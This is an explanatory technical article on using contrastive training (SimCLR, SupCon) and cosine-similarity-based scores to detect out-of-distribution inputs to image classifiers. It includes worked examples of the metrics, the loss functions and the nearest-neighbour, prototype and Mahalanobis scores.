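# Contrastive training and cosine similarity for out-of-distribution detection

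## The detection problem and the geometry of embeddings

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine learning model's training data. The problem is most familiar from image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will still label a fox "cat" or "dog", and may do so with high confidence. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023) contrasts the closed world, where the set of classes never changes, with the open world in which the classifier has to work. In the open world, a medical system can encounter a new disease, or a self-driving car an unknown object on the road.

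One family of detection methods relies on the geometry of a network's embeddings, which represent each image as a direction in a high-dimensional space. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how alike they are. Training with a contrastive loss pulls some pairs of images together and pushes others apart, so a fox should land away from both the cats and the dogs.

### Scores and thresholds

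An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data and belongs to one of the known classes. The cats and dogs are ID and the fox is OOD. A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) ≥ λ, the system accepts the input and classifies it. Otherwise, it sets the input aside, and a human expert can take over, as Winkens, Bunel and colleagues suggest for medical diagnosis in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020).

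Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, describe the usual way of choosing λ, which is to take the value at which the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. This requires no outliers, only ID images of cats and dogs, and it fixes in advance the share of them (5%) that someone will check needlessly. Some papers reverse the score. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) use high values to mark outliers, which changes only the direction of the inequality.

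"A different source" can mean two things. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish semantic shift, where the input belongs to a new class, from covariate shift, where the class is known but the image looks different. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and most people would want the classifier to recognise it. The standard benchmarks therefore test for new classes.

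The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists properties that a detector should have, including that it works on an existing model without retraining and does not harm accuracy on ID data. Contrastive methods usually require retraining, so they need to produce better embeddings to justify it.

### From an image to a direction

The encoder, the main part of the network, turns an image into a list of numbers called its embedding. In the experiments of Winkens and colleagues, this list has 6,144 entries. A projection head, a small two-layer network on top of the encoder, reduces the list to 128 entries, and the contrastive loss acts on this shorter vector. Ming and colleagues use a similar arrangement and divide the shorter vector by its length. Every vector then has length 1 and lies on a hypersphere (a sphere in many dimensions), so the vectors differ only in direction.

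Cosine similarity compares two directions:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose that embeddings have only two entries, and that the encoder turns a photograph of a cat into (3, 4) and the fox into (12, 5). Their dot product is 3 × 12 + 4 × 5 = 56, and their lengths are √(9 + 16) = 5 and √(144 + 25) = 13. The cosine is therefore 56/65, or about 0.86, an angle of about 30.5 degrees. A detector that compares the fox with this one cat would score them as rather similar.

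Some papers measure Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line kind, instead of an angle. For unit vectors the two are interchangeable as rankings. Expanding the square gives

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u · v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v),

because both lengths are 1 and the dot product of two unit vectors is their cosine. In the example, dividing by the lengths turns the cat into (0.600, 0.800) and the fox into (0.923, 0.385). Their squared distance is 0.104 + 0.173 = 0.277, and 2 − 2 × 0.8615 is also 0.277. The nearest vector is always the one with the largest cosine.

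Without the normalisation, distance and cosine similarity can give different closest matches. The vector (6, 8) points in the same direction as (3, 4), so their cosine is 1, but they lie 5 units apart. The vector (4, 3) is only 1.41 units from (3, 4), but their cosine is lower, at 0.96.

### Two ways to grade a detector

Suppose that a test with six pets and four foxes yields these scores:

| Images | Scores |
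|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (ID) | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.62 |
| Foxes (OOD) | 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 |

The first measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs it accepts, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so it can be found by counting pairs. Six pets and four foxes make 24 pairs. The fox at 0.85 scores below four of the pets, the fox at 0.70 below five, and the other two foxes below all six. The pet therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%, compared with an expected 50% for a detector that scores inputs at random.

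FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. With six pets, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.62. The foxes at 0.85 and 0.70 pass, and FPR95 is 50%. Lower is better, and random scores would give 95%.

AUROC and FPR95 can change by quite different amounts. If the lowest-scoring pet's score rises from 0.62 to 0.78, AUROC improves modestly, to 91.7%, while FPR95 drops by half, to 25%. FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical members of the known classes because they set the threshold.

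FPR95 depends on which class a paper treats as positive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat outliers as the positive class, as do Zhang and colleagues. Under that convention, the threshold is set to flag 95% of the foxes, and FPR95 is the share of pets wrongly flagged. In the original list, flagging every fox means flagging everything at or below 0.85, which includes two of the six pets, so FPR95 is 33% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under both conventions. FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers follow the same convention.

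### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect than far-OOD inputs because they closely resemble the ID classes. If dogs are an ID class, for example, a fox is near-OOD and a page of handwriting is far-OOD. Much of the research on small images uses CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. Both consist of 32×32-pixel colour photographs, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. They share no classes, and each serves as the near-OOD set for the other. The usual far-OOD sets include SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), Textures (surface patterns) and Places365 (scenes).

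Zhang and colleagues justify the grouping by image content. CIFAR images show particular objects, whereas digits, patterns and scenery differ from them in both meaning and low-level statistics, so a detector has more differences to use. The earlier *OpenOOD* (2022) similarly defines near-OOD data as differing only in meaning and far-OOD data as also showing an obvious change of visual domain. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same CIFAR groups.

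Near outliers are much harder to detect than far ones, even for recent detectors, and averaging results over both kinds hides most of the difference. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector built on CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. With CIFAR-100 as ID, its AUROC is 99.4% against SVHN but only 84.2% against CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as ID, its AUROC against CIFAR-100 is 91.8%, presumably because an outlier is less likely to closely match one of ten known classes than one of a hundred.

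Similarity to the ID data also varies within a single OOD dataset. CIFAR-100 contains leopards, which look somewhat like the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, and oak trees, which don't look like any CIFAR-10 class. Winkens and colleagues measure this difference by training several classifiers on the ID and OOD classes together and checking how much probability they give to the ID classes when the image is an outlier. The average is about 15% for leopards and about 0.5% for oak trees. They argue that near-OOD cases deserve more attention because they are more common in practice. For example, a diagnostic system will often see patients with unusual combinations of illnesses but will rarely receive output from a completely broken sensor.

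For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sort the test sets by how well existing detectors do on them, because its thousand classes are too varied for a clear division by meaning. Good far-OOD results on ImageNet therefore partly reflect this sorting.

### What cross-entropy leaves out

Most classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Once the network reliably gives cats a high probability of being cats, their loss is close to zero and further training on them changes little. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) therefore argue in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* that this loss does not push the network to learn more features than it needs to separate the labelled classes. If the shape of the face is enough to tell cats from dogs,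 the embedding does not have to record a bushy tail or a rust-coloured coat, so a fox with a dog-like face can be placed among the dogs.

Winkens and colleagues show this with a two-dimensional example. Every point has coordinates x₁ and x₂, and x₁ alone separates the two classes, so a network trained only on the labels can ignore x₂. If it does, an ID point and an outlier with the same x₁ have the same embedding, however much they differ in x₂, and any score computed from that embedding is the same for both. In their demonstration, training on the labels alone gave an AUROC of 0.67. With contrastive training, which also requires the network to distinguish points of the same class, the embedding stayed sensitive to x₂ and the AUROC rose to 1.00.

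Something similar happens with photographs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they used dogs as outliers, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats', and a score based on distance between features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

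Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, add that networks tend to rely on the cues that are easiest to learn. They blame this tendency for weak near-OOD detection, where only subtle differences separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones.

Li and colleagues go further and call detecting outliers with a supervised classifier misspecified. They argue that such a classifier can show whether an input produces unusual features or an uncertain label, neither of which is the same as coming from another distribution. As evidence, they trained an oracle, a linear classifier, on the features of both ID and OOD images, and on hard test sets even the oracle could not separate the two groups completely. The three-class experiment is close to a worst case, though. A network that must distinguish a hundred classes needs far more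 features than one that must distinguish three, and they also find that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Their objection applies most strongly to features learned from labels alone, which contrastive training tries to enrich. But it still applies to features learned in other ways. They estimate that even the largest network they tested, which was pretrained without labels, left more than 5% error that no score on its features could remove.

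The loss of information can also affect far outliers. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) study training sets whose images all come from one visual domain, such as medical scans. A feature shared by every training image doesn't help distinguish the classes, and they prove that, under idealised compression, supervised training discards such features completely. Real networks compress less thoroughly, but models trained on medical images still had an FPR95 of 53% against handwritten digits.

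In a follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions the embeddings of such models use. In six of eight datasets, the effective number was close to the number of classes, although each embedding had 2,048 entries. They also tested DINOv2, a general-purpose image network trained without labels, and found the opposite weakness. Its FPR95 was about 1% for images from other domains and 81% for unseen classes within the same domain. To detect an unseen class in the same domain, such as the fox, an embedding must keep details that the labels do not require and still separate the known classes.

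One response is outlier exposure, introduced by Hendrycks and colleagues, which also trains the network on auxiliary outliers (OOD examples distinct from those in the test). In the original version for classifiers, an extra loss term rewards a uniform class prediction on each outlier, so a network that classifies cats and dogs should give each class a probability of one half for a photograph of a teapot. Contrastive training can work without auxiliary outliers because it changes what the network has to learn from the cat and dog images themselves.

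## How SimCLR and SupCon arrange the embeddings

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a contrastive loss that needs no labels. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to labelled data as SupCon. Both losses compare each image, called the anchor, with positives, which should end up close to it, and negatives, which should end up far away. They differ in which images count as positives.

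### A SimCLR training step

A training step starts with a batch of N images. Chen and colleagues use 4,096 by default. The step then goes as follows:

1. Random alterations (cropping, colour changes and blurring) turn each image into two different copies, so the batch now holds 2N pictures.
2. The encoder turns each picture into an embedding, which has 2,048 entries for a standard ResNet-50.
3. The projection head shortens the embedding to 128 entries.
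4. Normalisation scales each short vector to length 1.
5. The loss compares every picture with all the others, and the optimiser adjusts the encoder and the head to lower it.

Each anchor has one positive, the other copy of the same image. The remaining 2N − 2 pictures are its negatives, so a batch of 4,096 images provides 8,190 of them. The loss for anchor i is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(sᵢₐ/τ) ]

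Here sᵢₚ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and its positive, and the sum runs over every picture except the anchor. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction behaves like a probability, so the SimCLR loss is a cross-entropy loss for picking out the other copy of the same image from 2N − 1 candidates.

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so the loss splits into two parts:

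ℓᵢ = −sᵢₚ/τ + log Σₐ exp(sᵢₐ/τ)

The first part of the loss falls as the similarity between the anchor and its positive rises, so minimizing it draws the two together. The second part falls as the similarities in its sum fall, so minimizing it pushes the negatives away from the anchor. That sum also includes the positive, but the first part always outweighs the positive's contribution to the second.

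Suppose τ = 0.5 and the anchor has one positive at cosine 0.8 and one negative at 0.2. The exponentials are e^1.6 = 4.95 and e^0.4 = 1.49, so the fraction is 4.95/6.44 = 0.77 and the loss is about 0.26. If training moves the positive to 0.95 and the negative to 0, the fraction rises to 0.87 and the loss falls to about 0.14. With a single negative, the loss depends only on the gap between the two cosines, so raising both by 0.1 would leave it unchanged.

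Khosla and colleagues derive the gradient of both losses, which gives the strength of each pull and push. In SimCLR, the positive pulls on the anchor with strength (1 − q)/τ, where q is the fraction above. Each negative pushes with strength equal to its share of the sum, divided by τ. In the example, both forces start at 0.46 and drop to 0.26 once the pair is better separated. If a second negative at cosine 0.6 is added to the original case, its share of the sum is 0.34, compared with 0.15 for the negative at 0.2, so it pushes more than twice as hard. The loss therefore pushes hardest on the images most easily confused with the anchor, without anyone having to select them.

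### SupCon and the use of labels

If a batch contains several cats, SimCLR treats every other cat as a negative, exactly as it treats a dog. SupCon uses the labels to turn those cats into positives. Let P be the set of the anchor's positives, which now includes its other copy and both copies of every other image in its class. The loss averages over them:

ℓᵢ = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [ exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(sᵢₐ/τ) ]

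It splits in the same way:

ℓᵢ = −(1/|P|) Σₚ sᵢₚ/τ + log Σₐ exp(sᵢₐ/τ)

The first part of the SupCon loss rewards a high average similarity between the anchor and its class. The second part is the same as in SimCLR, except that its sum contains many positives. As a result, each positive pulls the anchor with strength (1/|P| − q)/τ, where q is that positive's share of the sum, so a positive with q greater than 1/|P| pushes the anchor away.

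For example, let an anchor cat have two positives, at cosines 0.8 and 0.4, and one negative at 0.2, again with τ = 0.5. The shares are 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17. The distant positive pulls the anchor with strength 0.49, while the close one pushes it away slightly, with strength 0.14. The anchor therefore moves mainly towards the less similar cat, which makes the similarities within the class more even. The loss is 0.96. It cannot fall below log 2 ≈ 0.69, because two positives cannot both have a share of 1, so raw SupCon and SimCLR losses are not comparable.

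When Khosla and colleagues moved the average over the positives from outside the logarithm to inside it, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.7% to 67.4%.

Both methods classify images with a linear classifier trained on top of the finished encoder. With a ResNet-50, SupCon reached 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.0% and 75.3% for cross-entropy and 93.6% and 70.7% for SimCLR. Replacing cross-entropy with SupCon therefore need not reduce accuracy on the known classes, but relying on SimCLR alone does, especially when there are many classes.

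### What each loss leaves in the features

*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compares the arrangements that minimise the two kinds of loss. Without labels, the best arrangement spaces all images equally, so two cats are as far apart as a cat and a dog. With labels, all images of a class land on the same point, and the class points are equally spaced. For m classes, the cosine between any two class points is −1/(m − 1), so two classes would point in opposite directions and ten classes would be about 96 degrees apart.

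These are ideal cases. Spacing 50,000 images equally would take 49,999 dimensions, far more than the 128 that a projection head usually provides. Trained networks still show a large difference between the two losses. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and measured the variance within each class, which for unit vectors lies between 0 (all images coincide) and 1. It was 0.830 with the label-free loss and 0.014 with a slight variant of SupCon. An equal mix of the two gave 0.133. Features from the equal mix worked best for classifying eleven other datasets, averaging 69.1% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the supervised loss and 63.1% for the label-free one.

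SupCon can discard the details that distinguish kinds of dog. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, give the example of cats and dogs that may or may not be fluffy. The labels do not depend on fluffiness, so SupCon does not train the network to represent it. To test this on photographs, they grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad ones, trained a ResNet-18 with SupCon on the broad labels, and checked whether a linear classifier could recover the original classes from the embeddings. Its accuracy rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and then fell as the network lost the finer distinctions it had learned, although accuracy on the broad classes never dropped. The final accuracy was 26%, not far above the 20% expected from knowing the broad class and guessing among its five members. Adding a label-free contrastive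 loss raised it to 41%.

The SupCon formula alone does not cause this loss of detail. For a simplified linear network, Xue and colleagues prove that some solutions collapse the classes on the training images but still preserve the finer distinctions on new ones, while the solution with the smallest weights does not preserve them. They conjecture that ordinary training tends to find such simple solutions, in which case the collapse would result from the loss and the training algorithm together.

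SimCLR has to tell apart images of the same class, so it keeps more detail, but that detail may be of little use. Xue and colleagues show this by adding a random bit to each CIFAR-100 image as an extra channel, which helps to distinguish images but is unrelated to their content. A very narrow network trained without labels then recognised the broad class only 24% of the time, compared with 57% for a much wider one, which had room for both the bit and the content. In ordinary photographs, a network could similarly encode a background of grass or forest at the expense of the animal.

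The projection head also affects which information the embedding keeps. SimCLR trains the head's output to ignore the alterations made to each image. In one test of how much information about them is lost, Chen and colleagues included rotations among the alterations and trained a small network to identify which of four rotations an image had undergone. The network was right 67.6% of the time using the encoder's output and 25.6% using the head's, where guessing would give 25%. A detector that uses the head's output can therefore miss outliers that differ from the ID images in a property like rotation. The encoder's output is safer when we don't know in advance which detail will be unfamiliar.

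If the ideal SimCLR arrangement spaces all images equally, it is not obvious why a linear classifier can recover the classes so well. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) attributes the classifier's success to SimCLR's random alterations. Close crops of two different grey cats may look almost identical, so the encoder has to place them close together. SimCLR also pulls each crop towards the other altered copy of the same photograph, so the photographs of the two cats end up near each other. The paper argues that such overlaps gradually bring a whole class together without any labels.

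### Why outliers may land apart

Neither loss includes any outliers, so neither determines where the network places a fox. If the fox lands away from the cats and dogs, this is a by-product of what the network learned about them. One reason to expect this is that the network may have kept features, such as the shape of a tail, in which the fox differs from both classes. Another is that tight classes leave most of the hypersphere empty. Two random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly at a right angle, with a cosine typically within about 0.09 of zero, so an input that produces an unusual mixture of features is unlikely to land near a class by chance.

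However, a fox's embedding does not point in a random direction. If the fox shares the few features the network uses to recognise dogs, its embedding will fall among the dogs even when that class is tightly clustered. No training method can remove the problem entirely. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when the ID and OOD data overlap, because the same input could come from either source.

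Researchers disagree about whether compact classes help detection. The question also applies to ordinary classifiers, because long training with cross-entropy produces a similar arrangement, known as neural collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) argues that compact, well-separated classes generally improve detection because they overlap less with outliers. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, an extra loss term that forces each class to be compact, made detection worse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that neural collapse makes classifiers miss outliers with very simple structure. The two positions are compatible if compactness helps only when the network keeps the features that distinguish the outlier.

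Keshtmand and colleagues provide a direct comparison. They trained a ResNet-50 in three ways: with cross-entropy, with SupCon, and with MoCo, a label-free method that resembles SimCLR but takes its negatives from a stored queue of earlier embeddings. They then scored each test image by its distance from the nearest class, with these results (AUROC, %):

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Cross-entropy | MoCo | SupCon |
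|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.1 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 85.8 | 82.8 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.5 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.1 | 61.4 | 74.6 |

MoCo was competitive on the far outliers but much worse than the others on the near ones, even though its features varied in the most directions. Keshtmand and colleagues found that its classes differed little from the dataset as a whole, so near outliers that broadly resembled the dataset were hard to tell apart from them. Retaining detail seems not to be enough for near-OOD detection if the classes remain poorly separated. SupCon did best on both near pairs, but it beat cross-entropy by only 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points.

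### Combining the two: the method of Winkens and colleagues

Winkens and colleagues combine SimCLR with ordinary supervised training to try to get embeddings that both keep detail and separate the classes. Their encoder, a ResNet-50 with layers three times the usual width, feeds a projection head for the contrastive loss and a linear layer that predicts the class.

The network first trains for 1,000 epochs with the contrastive loss alone. It then trains on the sum of the contrastive loss and 100 times the cross-entropy loss, for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 200 on CIFAR-100. The large cross-entropy weight improves detection of near outliers. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the AUROC was 78.6% with a weight of 100 and 72.1% with a weight of 0.1.

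The second stage also uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the network can always lower its loss by making its outputs more extreme, which spreads out the embeddings. With label smoothing, more extreme outputs eventually stop lowering the loss, so the embeddings within each class stay closer together.

To score an image, Winkens and colleagues fit a Gaussian distribution to the encoder's outputs for each class and take the highest log density that any class gives to the new image, a score closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. Their main results compare as follows with earlier detectors (AUROC, %, with the ID dataset first):

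| Detector | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 77.1 | 86.4 | 89.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 77.5 | 88.2 | 99.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 75.7 | 93.3 | 98.4 |
| Winkens and colleagues | 78.3 | 92.9 | 99.5 |

In 2020, 78.3% was the best result they knew of for the first pair, but it is only 1.2 points above the simplest detector in the table, which uses the classifier's highest class probability as the score. The improvement on the second pair is larger, and the result nearly matches outlier exposure without using any auxiliary outliers.

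A detector with an AUROC of 78.3% also makes many errors at a practical threshold. FPR95 on the first pair was 81.8%, so the detector accepted about four in five outliers. FPR95 was 39.9% on the second pair and 2.8% on SVHN.

### How much comes from contrastive training

Winkens and colleagues also trained the same network with and without each of the two ingredients, and averaged five runs of each version (AUROC, %):

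| Training | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.9 | 81.1 | 96.7 |
| Label smoothing only | 74.1 | 90.8 | 99.2 |
| Contrastive training only | 72.1 | 90.9 | 98.8 |
| Both | 78.3 | 92.9 | 99.5 |

Label smoothing alone achieves most of the improvement, adding 10.2 of the 14.4 points on the first pair. It requires only a small change to the target probabilities, whereas contrastive training takes 1,000 extra epochs. Adding contrastive training to label smoothing gains another 4.2 points on the first pair, 2.1 on the second and 0.3 on the third. Contrastive training alone is about as good as label smoothing alone, so the two gains overlap considerably.

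The baseline is also weak, at 63.9%, which is 13 points below the published result for the highest class probability on the same pair. It uses the Gaussian score, which probably works badly when the classes are spread out, a problem that label smoothing corrects. The 14.4-point gain is therefore stronger evidence about making features suitable for this score than about contrastive training in general.

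Contrastive training seems to make errors more consistent across training runs. Winkens and colleagues ranked each outlier's score among the ID scores and measured how much its rank changed from run to run. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the standard deviation was 20.7 percentile points for the baseline and 10.6 for the full method, but label smoothing alone reduced it to 12.8. They suggest that a purely supervised network learns the features needed to detect near outliers only by chance, so different runs miss different images.

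Network size also accounts for part of the result. On the first pair, AUROC rose from 74.2% at the standard width to 77.1% at double, 78.3% at triple and 78.9% at quadruple the width. At the standard width, the full method scores below the highest class probability, which reaches 77.1%. Winkens and colleagues argue that contrastive training needs the extra capacity to store more features, and they found that the Mahalanobis detector did not benefit from a larger network. For the other detectors, they assume that the original researchers had already chosen the best network size. A higher temperature than the one Chen and colleagues preferred also helped.

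### Confusion log probability and the remaining errors

The confusion log probability (CLP) of Winkens and colleagues turns their comparison of leopards and oak trees into a general measure of how near a set of outliers is. It uses the average predictions of five classifiers trained jointly on the ID classes, the OOD classes and other datasets. For a set D of outlier test images,

CLP(D) = log [ (1/|D|) Σₓ Σₖ cₖ(x) ]

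where x runs over the images in D, k runs over the ID classes, and cₖ(x) is the average probability that the classifiers give to class k. The inner sum is the probability that they mistake the outlier for a member of any ID class. A value near 0 means that they often confuse the two, and a very negative value means that they almost never do. With CIFAR-10 as ID, CLP is −1.93 for leopards and −5.34 for oak trees.

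For whole datasets, they report the range across the OOD classes. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the range is −7.4 to −0.8 for CIFAR-100 and −12.1 to −7.6 for SVHN, so CIFAR-100 contains both near and far outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the range is −4.5 to −2.6, so all the outliers are fairly near. This helps explain why detecting them is so much harder.

CLP needs labelled outliers, so it can measure how hard an OOD test is but cannot be used to detect outliers. It also measures how visually confusable classes are, which does not always match how close they are in meaning. When Winkens and colleagues grouped classes by a related measure, the apples and oranges of CIFAR-100 ended up closer to house numbers than to other objects. Keshtmand and colleagues calculate CLP separately for each ID class instead of each OOD class, so their values are not comparable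 with these.

Contrastive training helped most with the nearest outliers, raising AUROC by 18 points for images with a CLP between −5 and 0. The worst remaining errors are still near outliers. Of the twelve CIFAR-100 images that the contrastive network most confidently accepted as CIFAR-10, seven were pickup trucks, two were buses and one was a streetcar. It matched all of them to the classes automobile or truck. The baseline made stranger errors. Among its twelve worst, it matched ten images, including a caterpillar, a forest and a lobster, to the class frog.

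Contrastive training corrected most of those stranger errors. The forest, for example, moved from the most familiar end of the ranking to the 86th percentile, where higher means less familiar. Part of this improvement is a selection effect, since a list of one network's worst errors will usually make the other network look better. Some pickup trucks moved the other way, one of them from the 49th percentile to the 8th. The remaining errors are easier to understand, because a pickup truck shares most of its visible features with the trucks and cars in the training set. Whether it counts as an outlier depends on how the dataset's creators defined the class "truck", and SimCLR has no access to that definition.

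## From embeddings to a detection score

To decide whether a new image is familiar, a detector has to reduce the image's embedding to a single numerical score. Most scores for contrastive embeddings compare the embedding with individual training images, with one prototype per class, or with the mean and spread of the training embeddings.

### Neighbours, prototypes and Mahalanobis distance

The nearest-neighbour score keeps the embeddings of the training images and looks for those most similar to the new embedding z:

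S(x) = cos(z, z₍ₖ₎)

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th most similar training embedding. With k = 1, the score is the test image's highest cosine similarity to any training image. A larger k prevents one odd or mislabelled training image from giving an outlier a high similarity score.

The prototype score replaces the training images with one unit vector μⱼ for each class j, usually the normalised average of the class's embeddings, and takes the largest cosine:

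S(x) = maxⱼ cos(z, μⱼ)

Mahalanobis distance also starts from the class averages but takes into account how widely each class spreads:

D²(x) = minⱼ (z − mⱼ)ᵀ Cⱼ⁻¹ (z − mⱼ)

Here mⱼ is the ordinary mean of class j, and Cⱼ is its covariance matrix, which measures how much the embeddings vary in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of Cⱼ divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction, so a deviation counts for more where the class varies little. Large distances indicate outliers, so the score is −D².

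Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) show in *SSD* why this scaling helps. They tested how well each principal direction of the embeddings, on its own, separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The directions with the most variance separated the two datasets worst, yet they dominate an unscaled Euclidean distance.

### One fox, three scores

Suppose that embeddings are unit vectors with two entries, so a single angle describes each one. Five training dogs have embeddings at 0°, 10°, 20°, 30° and 40°. Five training cats, which look much more alike, have embeddings at 76°, 78°, 80°, 82° and 84°. The dog and cat prototypes are therefore at 20° and 80°. A fox has an embedding at 60°, which is the vector (0.500, 0.866).

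1. The nearest training image is the cat at 76°, or (0.242, 0.970). The cosine is 0.500 × 0.242 + 0.866 × 0.970 = 0.961.
2. The cat prototype is 20° away and the dog prototype 40° away, with cosines of 0.940 and 0.766. The prototype score is 0.940.
3. For Mahalanobis distance, we can use the angles themselves, whose variance is 200 for the dogs and 8 for the cats. The squared distance is 40²/200 = 8 to the dogs and 20²/8 = 50 to the cats, so D² is 8.

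The fox is closer to the cats by angle but closer to the dogs by Mahalanobis distance, because the dogs vary so much more. To see which scores would catch it, compare it with an unusual but genuine dog at −5°:

| Score | Fox at 60° | Dog at −5° | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 0.961 | 0.996 | Dog |
| Nearest neighbour, k = 2 | 0.951 | 0.966 | Dog |
| Nearest neighbour, k = 3 | 0.940 | 0.906 | Fox |
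| Largest cosine to a prototype | 0.940 | 0.906 | Fox |
| D², one variance per class | 8.0 | 3.1 | Dog |
| D², same variance for both classes | 3.8 | 6.0 | Fox |
| D², all ten pets as one cluster | 0.1 | 3.0 | Fox |

The prototype score fails because it doesn't account for how spread out the dogs are. The nearest-neighbour score works for small k but fails at k = 3, because the third-nearest neighbour in a sparse class is too far away. However, a single outlier can mislead the score at k = 1. If the training set also contained an unusual dog at 58°, the fox's score with k = 1 would rise to 0.999 and exceed the genuine dog's, whereas k = 2 would still rank the two correctly.

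Mahalanobis distance works only when each class has its own variance. Treating all the pets as one cluster gives the worst result, because the fox lies near the middle of the combined data. This is less of a problem with high-dimensional embeddings, because an outlier can also differ in directions along which none of the known classes vary.

### What the length of an embedding adds

Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, also called its norm. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that length helps to detect outliers and included it in their score:

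S(x) = maxₘ cos(z, zₘ) · ‖z‖

where m runs over the training images. An image therefore looks familiar if its embedding is long and points in nearly the same direction as that of a training image.

It is surprising that length matters, because SimCLR normalises the embeddings before computing its loss. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening the embeddings is an easy way for the network to raise the cosine between two copies of an image. For example, the embeddings (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.88. Increasing both first entries to 10 raises the cosine to 0.995, although the distance between the embeddings is still 1. The network trains only on ID images, so their embeddings should grow longer than those of outliers. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, length separated the datasets better as training went on, which supports the explanation but doesn't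 prove it.

To compare the two parts of the score, Tack and colleagues used networks trained on a single class, with the other classes of the same dataset as outliers. The training also involved rotated images as negatives. Averaged over the classes, the AUROC (%) was:

| Dataset | Cosine only | Length only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.12 | 92.70 | 93.32 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 86.57 | 87.71 | 88.79 |
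| ImageNet-30 | 83.18 | 88.56 | 89.32 |

Length alone beat cosine alone on all three datasets, so a detector that normalises all its embeddings can discard a useful signal. This advantage may not extend to images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) point out in *CADet* that such changes typically lengthen the embedding, which would make CSI score the altered image as more likely to be in-distribution.

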